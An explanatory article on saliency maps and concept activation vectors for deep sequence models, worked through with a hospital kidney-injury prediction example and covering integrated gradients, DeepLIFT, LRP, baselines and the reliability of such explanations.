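# Saliency maps and concept activation vectors for deep sequence models: how they work and how far to trust them

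## What saliency maps and concept vectors measure

Saliency maps and concept activation vectors are techniques for explaining what a trained neural network does with its input. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. During training, a program adjusts the constants in that chain, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody chooses the weights individually, and an engineer who reads them can learn almost nothing about why the network gave a particular answer.

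A saliency map gives each part of one input a score for its effect on the output. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in the network's internal values that represents an idea, such as "infection" or "stripes", that a person has illustrated with examples. The person can use the vector to test whether the output depends on that idea. Much of the early work on both techniques used photographs. Sequence models, whose input is an ordered series such as hourly measurements, DNA letters or words, pose additional difficulties.

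### A hospital stay as a table

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects roughly 10 to 20 per cent of hospitalised adults, according to Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*. Doctors diagnose it largely from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys stop filtering it. The damage is already under way when creatinine rises, so several groups have trained networks to predict the injury from hospital data. Lee and colleagues used 51 variables per patient: age, sex, body-mass index, six vital signs and 42 laboratory values.

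With one row per hour for two days, such a record becomes a table of T = 48 time steps by D = 51 variables, or 2,448 cells. Many cells start out empty because hospitals don't run all 42 blood tests every hour. For one of their networks, Lee and colleagues filled the gaps with zeros and added a mask of ones and zeros marking which values were measured. Text can be arranged the same way, with one row per token (a word or word fragment), and so can DNA, with one row per letter and four columns for A, C, G and T.

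Three families of network handle sequences like these, and the kidney study trained one of each.

- **Recurrent networks** take the rows in order and keep a running vector of memory, updated at every step, so that the vector after hour 48 condenses the whole stay.
- **Convolutional networks** slide a short filter, perhaps six hours long, down the table and do the same sum at every position. The filter responds to a steep rise in creatinine whether it comes on the first night or the second.
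- **Transformers** compute for every position a weighted mixture of all positions, with weights that depend on the data, so a blood pressure reading at hour 3 can bear directly on hour 47.

Only the convolutional network needed the hourly table. The other two took a list of events, each consisting of a variable, a time and a value, so their input had no empty cells.

### Activation, logit, gradient, baseline

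A simplified kidney model, with invented numbers, serves as the example here. It takes the 48 × 51 table and predicts injury within the next two days. The data pass through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector for the input, say 64 numbers, called that layer's activation. The model then produces a logit, a raw score that a fixed formula converts to a probability. A logit of 0 means 50 per cent, 0.4 means 60 per cent and 5 means 99.3 per cent. Explanation methods often use the logit because the probability changes very little when it is close to 0 or 100 per cent. For example, raising the logit from 5 to 5.1 raises the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

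A gradient is a rate of change. Suppose an analyst changes one patient's creatinine at hour 40 from 1.40 to 1.41 milligrams per decilitre, leaves every other cell alone, and the logit rises from 0.400 to 0.412. The logit is rising at about 1.2 units per milligram per decilitre. The full gradient is the list of these rates for all 2,448 cells, which software computes in a single backward pass.

Unlike a plain gradient, many attribution methods need a baseline, a reference input that stands for "no information". They divide the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline among the input features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists the common baselines as all zeros, the population average, and a sample from the training data.

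The choice of baseline can decide how much credit an input receives. Suppose a patient's creatinine has been 1.4 since admission. If the baseline is a population average of 0.9, creatinine can receive a lot of credit for the predicted risk, but if the baseline is the patient's own admission value, it receives none. Both results are valid answers to different questions. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, a method for explaining time-series models, even argue that the choice of what counts as "absent" is the explanation, since a stretch of signal has no natural off state.

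### Which cells, and which concepts

An analyst who computes a saliency map wants to know which cells of this input the output responds to. For one patient of the kidney model, the result is another 48 × 51 table. Its largest entries might be creatinine at hour 40, then urea in the same hour and, with a minus sign, systolic blood pressure at hour 31, where a lower reading would have pushed the predicted risk up. (Millimetres of mercury and milligrams per decilitre are not comparable, so the analyst has to put the variables on a common scale first.)

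A saliency map measures how the model's score responds to changes in the input. Typing a lower creatinine value into the record would lower the score but would not improve the patient's kidney function. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that gradient attributions describe associations, and that they support causal claims only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state.

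A clinician may want to know whether the model takes account of infection, but no single cell or column in the data records it. Infection shows up as a combination of temperature, heart rate, white cells and antibiotics over many hours. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs, which let the user define a concept by examples. The clinician collects stays with an infection and stays without one, and a simple classifier finds the direction in the 64-number activation space that leads from the stays without infection towards those with it. This direction is the CAV. The analyst then measures how fast the logit changes as a patient's activation moves along the CAV, a quantity called conceptual sensitivity. For one patient in the kidney model, it might be +0.3, meaning that a slightly more infection-like internal state would raise the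 predicted risk.

The concept doesn't have to be an input variable or anything the model's developers had in mind. The original researchers tested whether an image classifier's "zebra" output depended on stripes, using photographs of striped things they had gathered themselves.

In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, a study of a real kidney-injury model, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) stress that a concept's presence is separate from its influence. A patient's activation can lie well towards the "infection" side while the logit stays flat along that direction. In that case the network has encoded the infection but does not use it. Conversely, a high sensitivity does not show that the patient has an infection.

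### One patient or a whole class

A saliency map is a local explanation, meaning it applies to one input. A global explanation covers a whole class, such as all patients who went on to develop kidney injury. Kim and colleagues considered it a weakness of saliency maps that a person has to examine them one at a time to draw any conclusion about a class. Their TCAV score is global. If conceptual sensitivity to infection is positive for 82 of 100 injury patients, the score is 0.82. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so 82 barely perceptible responses give the same score as 82 large ones.

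The division is loose, because conceptual sensitivity is itself a local quantity and analysts can average saliency maps over a cohort. *Early Prediction and Prognosis in Acute Kidney Injury Using a Biomarker-Aware Transformer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies integrated gradients, a saliency method with a baseline, to both a single patient and a cohort. For one 62-year-old man with 475 recorded events, the highest-ranked items included creatinine, urea, estimated kidney filtration and diastolic blood pressure. Over the cohort, medication exposure became more prominent. An analyst would therefore need both rankings to understand what drove this man's score and what drove scores across the cohort.

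Averaging attributions across patients also loses information. If a drug raises the logit in half the patients and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its mean attribution is zero. Hour 40 may fall during one patient's decline and another's recovery, so an hour-by-hour average mixes the two. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) makes the strong claim that no flat list of scores can be a faithful global explanation of a time-series model.

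### Three meanings of "reliable"

A doctor who asks whether an explanation of the kidney model is reliable could mean any of three things:

- **Faithful to the model.** The explanation agrees with what the network actually computes.
- **Stable.** It stays put when something irrelevant changes, such as a little measurement noise.
- **Correct about the world.** What it picks out really has to do with kidneys failing.

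Suppose the map for a patient highlights the creatinine column, and the doctor finds this sensible because she would have looked at creatinine too. If the network in fact relies mostly on the mask, which records which tests were ordered, the map is medically reasonable but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and they argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They add that an approximation of a complicated function will always fail somewhere, so researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of looking for single counterexamples.

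There is still no settled way to measure that degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies with differing assumptions, whose results vary across tasks and models. Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement does not indicate error, since the methods measure different things, but a doctor with a single map cannot tell how much.

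The opposite failure, in which a map describes the model accurately but misleads readers about the world, happens easily with hospital data. Nurses usually draw routine blood samples in the early morning, in time for the ward round, so a test at an odd hour often means that somebody was worried. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the time of day at which a clinician orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. A kidney model could learn the same pattern. A map that highlighted "creatinine measured at 3 a.m." would then be accurate about the model, but the timing would reflect the staff's concern rather than the patient's biology. Creatinine itself can also be misread as a cause of kidney injury. It ranked high in the gradient attributions of Mincu and colleagues, who point out that it is part of the definition of kidney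 injury and not the cause.

The reader's purpose determines which of the two properties matters more. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared two versions of one attribution method. The first credits only the variables that the model uses, while the second also spreads credit to variables correlated with them. The first was far more useful to loan applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk of default. The second was better at finding the 40 genes, among 1,000 candidates, that determined a simulated drug response. Auditing a hospital's kidney model is like the loan case, and looking for causes of kidney injury is closer to the gene search.

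Stability is the easiest of the three to check and probably the weakest evidence. A procedure that coloured the last six creatinine values red for every patient would be stable but would reveal nothing about the network. Instability is harder to interpret than it seems. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that harmless noise or a slight movement of a lead can drastically shift the heatmap for a heart trace while the prediction stays the same. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) compared maps for predictions five minutes apart in two intensive-care patients with circulatory failure. The maps changed markedly, although a patient's condition seldom does in five minutes.

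A saliency map that changes between similar inputs with similar outputs might well be faithful, because the network itself can be erratic. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers commonly treat such a change as proof of unfaithfulness, assuming that similar inputs with similar outputs must involve similar reasoning. But one of the recurrent models that Lee and colleagues tested at a second hospital scored anywhere from 0.498 to 0.851 depending on the prediction time, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk.

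The stability of a heatmap also depends on both the network and the method used to produce the map. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared heatmaps from three chest X-ray classifiers before and after the last phase of training, using only the 2,430 images that all three classified correctly both times. With one gradient-based method, InceptionV3's maps overlapped most (0.777, against 0.699 for DenseNet201). With a closely related method, the order of these two networks reversed (0.643 against 0.690). A vendor's claim that a model's explanations are stable is therefore of little use unless the vendor names the method. Some of the change in the maps may have been right, since training had changed the weights.

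### Why the eye is no help

Much of people's confidence in saliency maps comes from images. Viewers feel reassured when a heatmap covers the dog and leaves out the lawn. This shows only that the map is plausible, but viewers can at least spot a map that is plainly absurd. With 50 laboratory values over 48 hours, they lose even that check, because no doctor can tell by looking whether the cell for bicarbonate at hour 31 should be bright.

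Single time steps also carry little meaning. Menadjiev and colleagues give the example of a cardiologist who is told that "sample 137 was important". Cardiologists read a heartbeat as a series of named waves, so two samples of the same height can mean different things if they belong to different waves.

Saliency maps can be very large. The intensive-care records that Yadav and Subbian used have 231 variables at 2,016 five-minute steps, or 465,696 cells per patient. Their model makes a new prediction at every step, and each prediction has its own map, so a complete set of maps for one stay contains about 939 million numbers.

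## Computing a saliency map for a sequence

To rely on a saliency map, a reader needs to know which output the analyst chose to explain, which method they used and, for most methods, which baseline. Software usually has a default for each, and a different choice can turn a map with two bright cells into a blank one.

### Which output to explain

If the kidney model makes a prediction every hour, it has 48 outputs, each with its own map. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, study the simpler case of a network that gives one answer after the last time step. In an hourly model that uses only past data, the prediction at hour 30 cannot depend on hours 31 to 48, so its map is zero for those hours. To find out why the risk rose between hour 30 and hour 40, an analyst can explain the difference between the two predictions.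 For the plain gradient, the map of that difference is the hour-40 map minus the hour-30 map. Networks that produce text have one output per token. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, computed a separate map for each piece of a German translation and found that "morgen" depended mostly on the English word "morning".

The analyst also has to choose whether to compute the gradient of the logit or of the probability. For a yes/no output, the probability p comes from the logit z through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), so the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). Suppose creatinine raises the logit of two patients at the same rate, 1.2 units per milligram per decilitre. For the patient with a logit of 0.4, the probability rises at a rate of 0.29 per milligram per decilitre.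 For the patient with a logit of 5, where the sigmoid is almost flat, the rate is only 0.008. Using the probability multiplies every cell in a patient's map by the same factor, so the cells keep the same ranking within that map. But anyone comparing the two patients' probability maps would think that creatinine hardly mattered for the patient at higher risk.

The same flattening affects methods that use a baseline. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) add two inputs to form a logit and set the baseline to zero, where the probability is 0.5. When the inputs are 50 and 0, their method assigns the whole 0.5 rise in probability to the first input. When both inputs are 100, it assigns 0.25 to each. The first input's score halves even though its contribution to the logit doubles, so they compute scores for the logit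 instead of the probability.

With several classes the logit has a problem of its own. Suppose the kidney model chooses between no injury, mild injury and severe injury. A function called the softmax turns the three logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and only the differences between the logits affect the result. If a fever raised all three logits equally, it would light up the logit map for severe injury without changing any probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of a class's probability y_c with respect to an input x:

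∂y_c/∂x = y_c × (∂z_c/∂x − Σᵢ yᵢ ∂zᵢ/∂x)

The probability map is y_c times the difference between the class's own logit map and a probability-weighted average of every class's logit map. Subtracting the average can change the map a great deal. In a photograph analysed in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), a logit heatmap for "tiger cat" also covers a boxer dog, but a heatmap based on probabilities does not. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) deliberately adds the same term to every logit, and this term depends strongly on one corner of a late layer. The change badly distorts the logit maps but leaves the network's probabilities, and the maps computed from them, unchanged.

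The literature gives conflicting advice on whether to use probabilities or logits. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods that fail when the gradient vanishes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests whether methods find a planted trigger, reports that methods averaging gradients along a path do better on logits. For plain gradients, neither was consistently better.

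The difference between two logits, such as severe minus mild, avoids both problems, because any term common to all classes cancels and no sigmoid flattens the gradient. The analyst must also choose which classes to compare, since the reasons for predicting severe rather than mild injury may differ from the reasons for predicting severe injury rather than none. A model with a single yes/no logit needs no subtraction, because that logit is already the difference between "yes" and "no".

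### The gradient and gradient times input

The plain gradient is the oldest of these methods for deep networks. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximated the network near one input with a linear function and used the slopes as scores. If F is the chosen output and xᵢ is one cell of the input, the score is ∂F/∂xᵢ. The paper then took the largest absolute value across the colour channels, which left one score per pixel. The same step on a patient's table would leave one score per hour, without showing which variable mattered or in which direction.

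A network with a single memory cell shows what the formulas do. At each step it halves its memory and adds the new input:

hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

If the memory starts at zero and the input is (4, 0, 1), the memory becomes 4, then 2, then 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, which is the output. In terms of the inputs, the output is h₃ = 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃, so the gradient is (0.25, 0.5, 1) for any input to this network. The gradient shows how strongly the output would respond to a change at each step, but it does not account for the size of the inputs.

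Gradient times input, xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ, takes account of the size of each input. Here it gives (1, 0, 1), which adds up to the output of 2. The large early value scores the same as the small recent one because its influence has faded. The scores are in units of the output, so an analyst can compare blood pressure with creatinine without first putting them on a common scale. The drawback is that an input of zero always scores zero, even though the output here would respond to a change in x₂. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that if black is coded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

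Suppose a final step caps the output at 1. The memory still reaches 2, so the output is 1, and no small change to any input will alter it. The gradient is therefore (0, 0, 0), and so is gradient times input. Yet the output would have been 0 if nothing had happened at the three steps. The cap is a crude version of a saturated sigmoid, and many units in real networks flatten out similarly.

Thresholds cause the opposite error, a score that is too large. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit whose output is zero until its input exceeds 10 and then rises one for one with the input. At an input of 10.01, the output is 0.01, but gradient times input gives a score of 10.01. A patient's reading that has barely crossed an alarm limit could therefore appear as a very bright cell in the map.

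### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues devised integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The method moves from the baseline x′ to the input x in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each cell has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the capped example with a baseline of zero, the memory at the third step is 2α. The gradient is (0.25, 0.5, 1) for the first half of the path, where the memory is below the cap, and zero for the second half. The average gradient is therefore (0.125, 0.25, 0.5), and multiplying it by the input (4, 0, 1) gives (0.5, 0, 0.5).

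These scores add up to 1, exactly the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. Integrated gradients always have this property, called completeness. At each point on the path, F changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all cells, of each cell's gradient times the rate at which its value changes. Adding up those rates along the whole path gives the total change in F.

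Computers approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, each of which needs its own gradient. Completeness provides a check on the approximation, because the scores should add up to the total change in the output. With 5 equal steps, two fall below the cap and the result is (0.4, 0, 0.4), which adds up to 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps, the sum is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for their translation network, a recurrent model with a highly irregular response.

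If the baseline is (4, 0, 0), the early event is already present, and it alone brings the memory at the third step to the cap, 0.25 × 4 = 1. Moving from there to (4, 0, 1) doesn't change the output, so integrated gradients gives (0, 0, 0). Completeness holds too, because the scores add up to the difference in output, which is zero.

The zero baseline shows how the two events together account for an output of 1, and the other baseline shows what the late event added once the early one had happened. If the events were abnormal blood results, a doctor who saw only the blank map might conclude that the model had ignored both. The choice of baseline affects what the map measures, and the analyst cannot use completeness to check whether they chose the right baseline.

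The straight-line path is also a choice, since any other path from baseline to input preserves completeness too, though it may treat interchangeable inputs unequally, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line always treats such inputs equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give sets of conditions that do single out integrated gradients.

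Even a unique answer may not match intuition. Suppose an alarm's strength equals the weaker of two warning signs, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. From a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the weaker sign. A method based on Shapley values from game theory, which averages over the orders in which the signs could appear, gives each sign half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

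### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but it takes them from a cloud of points around the input. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the input n times, compute a gradient for each copy and take the mean:

SGᵢ = (1/n) × Σₖ [∂F/∂xᵢ at x + εₖ]

where each εₖ is a fresh draw of noise. They suspected that much of the speckle in image maps came from slopes that fluctuate over tiny distances, and averaging reduces it. They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the input's range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged these settings by looking at photographs, so the recommendation may not carry over to blood results.

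In the capped example the range is 4. With noise at 20 per cent of that range, about 14 per cent of copies fall below the cap, and the map is about (0.03, 0.07, 0.14). With 10 per cent noise, only 1.5 per cent of copies fall below the cap, so a run of 50 has a nearly even chance of containing none, which leaves the map blank. SmoothGrad is therefore an unreliable remedy for saturation.

Patient tables need a separate noise level for each variable, and adding noise to a mask of ones and zeros makes little sense. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, but averaging their absolute values does not give the gradient of any blurred model. Averaging also doesn't fix flaws in the underlying method, such as the sensitivity to shifted inputs described in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017).

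### Passing scores back through the layers

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, handles flat regions without following a path. The analyst runs the network on the input and on a baseline, called the reference, and records how much each unit differs between the two runs. For a nonlinear step from x to y, the method replaces the slope with a multiplier, Δy/Δx, where Δ means the difference from the reference. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. The method multiplies these factors backwards through the network, in the same way as ordinary gradients, to get a total multiplier mᵢ for each input. The input's score is mᵢ × Δxᵢ. The scores add up to the change in the output, as they did in the first version of the method, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016).

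In the capped example with a zero reference, the memory changes by 2 and the output by 1, so the cap's multiplier is 0.5. This halves the contributions from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, 0, 0.5), which matches integrated gradients but takes only one backward pass. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that this version of DeepLIFT amounts to integrated gradients applied one layer at a time.

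Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output itself, called relevance, and divides it among the units that produced it. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j (its value times the weight between them), then unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

In the example, the relevance of h₃ is the capped output, 1. Half of h₃ came from the old memory and half from x₃, so each receives 0.5. The old memory came entirely from x₁, because x₂ was zero, so x₁ receives the memory's 0.5 and the result is again (0.5, 0, 0.5). The division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 1.00 and −0.99 sum to 0.01, so the formula would assign them 100 and −99 times the relevance being divided. A common variant adds a small constant ε to the denominator to prevent this, but some relevance is then lost.

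| Method | Uncapped output | Capped output | Gradients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.25, 0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Gradient times input | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 20–300 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 20–300 |
| SmoothGrad, 20 per cent noise | (0.25, 0.5, 1) | about (0.03, 0.07, 0.14) | about 50 |
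| DeepLIFT, reference (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 backward pass |
| LRP | (1, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 backward pass |

Methods that agree on one small example can differ on another. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) states that DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient times input coincide if the baseline is zero and every nonlinear step maps zero to zero. The capped example meets that condition, but gradient times input still differs from the other two. Sarpong and Commey give a narrower condition for LRP to match gradient times input. The network must have no constant terms, and its nonlinear steps must be rectifiers, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

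DeepLIFT and LRP attributions also depend on how a network implements its function. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that give the same output for every input, although one subtracts 1 from x₁ before a rectifier and the other subtracts it afterwards. For the input (3, 1) and a zero reference, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other, while integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Two training runs could therefore produce networks with identical predictions but different DeepLIFT maps.

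Shrikumar and colleagues left the use of DeepLIFT on recurrent networks as an open question, and Sarpong and Commey warn that its similarity to integrated gradients breaks down in networks with attention, the weighted mixing central to transformers. Integrated gradients is the safer default for sequence models if the analyst has enough compute for the extra passes.

### Baselines for measurements, gaps and symbols

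Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Sundararajan and colleagues add that it should contain no signal and have a score close to zero, by which they mean a probability. A logit of zero is a 50 per cent risk, which is far from neutral for kidney injury. If the average patient has a 10 per cent risk, the baseline logit is about −2.2, and the attributions for a patient with a logit of 0.4 sum to about 2.6.

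Analysts usually standardise measurements by subtracting the training average and dividing by the standard deviation, so a zero baseline represents a patient whose every value stays at the average for 48 hours. Few real patients look like that. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, identify two further problems. Halfway along the path from the baseline to the input, every peak and dip is half its size, but the temporal pattern is unchanged, so the gradients don't measure how the model responds when that pattern is disrupted. The scaled-down series may also be unlike anything in the training data. They propose a version of integrated gradients for time series that leaves some segments at their original values.

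Another remedy is to use real patients as baselines and average the maps, though 200 steps for each of 50 patients means computing 10,000 gradients. Using the patient's own admission values as the baseline takes less computation and suits a doctor who wants to know what has changed since admission. The choice of baseline can change the map drastically. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which a zero baseline and an average baseline gave opposite signs for most features.

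If the analyst fills missing values with zeros and also uses a zero baseline, those values stay at zero along the whole path, so their scores are always zero. Any effect of a missing value can then appear only in the scores for the mask that marks which tests were done. The baseline therefore needs a mask too.

Suppose a model adds 0.8 to the logit when staff order a creatinine test, and another 0.5 for each standard deviation by which the result exceeds the average. If the result is one standard deviation above average, a baseline that keeps the patient's own mask attributes 0.5 to the result and nothing to the ordering of the test. With an empty mask, the result still gets 0.5, but the ordering gets 0.8. Someone auditing the model for reliance on staff behaviour needs the empty mask, even though its path includes inputs in which a test is only partly measured, which never occur in training.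 A doctor interested only in the results can keep the patient's mask, but this hides the larger effect of ordering the test.

Some hospitals' software fills a gap with the last known value instead. One blood sample may then occupy twelve hourly cells. The analyst should add up those cells' scores before comparing the sample with a variable measured every hour.

Letters and words have no natural zero. In a DNA table, each row has a 1 in the column for its letter and 0 in the other three, so a row of zeros doesn't represent any letter. Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results with two alternatives. In one, they filled every row with the background frequencies of the letters, which were 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, C, G and T in their simulated data. In the other, they shuffled the sequence several times and averaged the maps. Shuffling keeps the count of each letter but destroys the order,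 so the scores reflect how the letters are arranged rather than how common each one is. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replaced the word vectors with zeros. This isn't valid input either, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

### Settings to report

In July 2026 Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They based it on their taxonomy, which sorts methods by five choices: how the method represents an absent input, which baseline it uses, which path it follows, how it perturbs inputs, and what quantity it passes back through the layers. An entry for integrated gradients on the kidney model might look like this, with invented results.

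| Item | Entry for the kidney model |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Convolutional network; logit for injury within two days, predicted at hour 48 |
| Features and display | One score per cell, signed, no clipping or smoothing |
| Baseline | Training average for results; empty mask |
| Meaning of "absent" | Cell takes its baseline value |
| Path | Straight line, 200 steps |
| Guarantees | Completeness; same map for networks with identical outputs |
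| Approximation error | Scores add up to 2.57, against a true difference of 2.60 |
| Sanity check | Whether the map changes when random weights replace the trained ones |
| Faithfulness and stability | One measured result for each |
| Known weaknesses | Creatinine and urea rise together; unrealistic series along the path |

Their own worked example for an image classifier is equally detailed. It specifies the logit as the target, a blurred image as the baseline and 200 steps, and gives an error below 1 per cent relative to a run of 2,000 steps.

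Two researchers proposed the checklist, and it is not an agreed standard. It has no separate item for missing data or for the time of the prediction, and studies of patient records should add both. Without these details, another team could use the same model, method and number of steps and still produce a different map for the same patient.

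## Multivariate time series: finding the moment and the variable

A saliency map can highlight the wrong cells even when a team has documented every setting. Two faults are common when the input has many variables and time steps. Some maps leave the early steps blank even though the network relied on them. Others highlight the right time step but mark almost every variable in it, so a doctor would learn that hour 31 mattered but not whether to look at creatinine or potassium.

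Researchers can't detect these faults using real patient records, because nobody knows which cells the network used. They therefore generate tables of noise and plant a signal in a known block of cells. A network that classifies these tables accurately must be using at least some of those cells, so a good map should highlight them.

### Why the early hours fade

In the memory-cell network used earlier to compare methods, the gradient halved with every step back in time. Over 48 hourly steps, the gradient for the first hour would be 0.5⁴⁷, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a common kind of recurrent network, learn how much to forget at each step. They multiply the old memory by a "forget gate", a number between 0 and 1, and the gradient shrinks by the same factor on its way back. The first hour keeps 62 per cent of its gradient if the forget gate is 0.99 at every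 step, but 0.7 per cent if it is 0.9.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested LSTMs on tables of random noise with 100 variables and 100 time steps. They added 1 to a box of cells in one class and subtracted 1 in the other. With the box at steps 30 to 70, the LSTM was 98.6 per cent accurate, but its gradient map highlighted only the last few steps and had an overlap score of 0.000. With the box in the first 30 steps, the score was again 0.000, but accuracy was only 53.4 per cent, barely better than guessing. This second network hadn't learned the signal, so its map was right to leave out the box. An analyst who sees a map with blank early steps therefore can't tell from the map alone whether the network ignored those steps or the map failed to show their influence. Replacing the early readings and checking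 whether the output changes would help.

Their remedy, input-cell attention, changes the network so that at each step the LSTM receives a few weighted mixtures of all the rows so far instead of the current row alone. It learns the weights during training. The last step then has a direct connection to hour 1, so the gradient no longer has to pass through 47 forget gates. Overlap rose to between 0.10 and 0.12 wherever the box was. Even a map of exactly the planted box would score well below 1, because the score compares the map with the absolute values of the data, including noise.

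In a more realistic test, volunteers performed a task in a brain scanner and then rested, and the network had to identify the task from the scans. Networks trained on the rest periods alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70 per cent of the cells that the LSTM's map ranked in the top tenth came from rest. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 per cent, but removing the cells that ranked highest for the modified network lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6 per cent, so the LSTM had been using cells that its own map missed.

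A hospital that already runs an LSTM would have to train a new network to benefit from input-cell attention, and the resulting saliency maps would explain that network, not the original LSTM.

### The right hour, and every variable in it

The 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues was the first systematic comparison of saliency methods across network types for multivariate time series. It combines ten ways of placing a signal with seven kinds of background noise to make 70 datasets, in which each sample is a table of 50 variables by 50 time steps. The signal fills a central rectangle in the Middle Box design and a rectangle that changes position from sample to sample in Moving Box. Other designs confine the signal to a few variables or a few time steps, so that it covers less than 5 per cent of the table.

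The team trained LSTMs with and without input-cell attention, transformers, and temporal convolutional networks, which are convolutional networks designed for sequences. They applied six gradient-based methods, three methods that replace inputs and measure the change in output, and one method based on Shapley values, with a random ranking as a control. The main results cover only networks with more than 95 per cent accuracy, which rules out most cases where the network had failed to learn.

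The maps were scored on precision, the share of the highlighted saliency that falls on cells with planted signal, and recall, the share of the planted signal that the map highlights. Most maps found the right time steps. Within those steps, recall across variables was very high and precision very low, because the maps marked nearly every variable regardless of its value. For ordinary LSTMs, masking the top-ranked cells reduced accuracy about as much as masking cells at random. The type of network affected precision and recall more than anything else, and no saliency method was clearly better than the others. A team with poor maps may therefore gain little by switching from integrated gradients to DeepLIFT.

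Ismail and colleagues also gave the same tables to an ordinary image network, and its maps identified the planted cells much better. When they unrolled pictures of handwritten digits into a single variable with 784 steps, the temporal network's maps were readable too. Even with just two variables of 392 steps each, the maps were harder to read. They concluded that saliency breaks down when time and variables are mixed, but did not determine the exact mechanism.

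A simplified network shows how part of the problem could arise. Suppose its first layer reduces each hour to one number, 0.6 × creatinine + 0.5 × potassium, and the later layers receive only that number. If the logit rises by 2 per unit of this sum at hour 31 and by 0.1 at hour 10, the gradients are:

| | Creatinine | Potassium |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Hour 31 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

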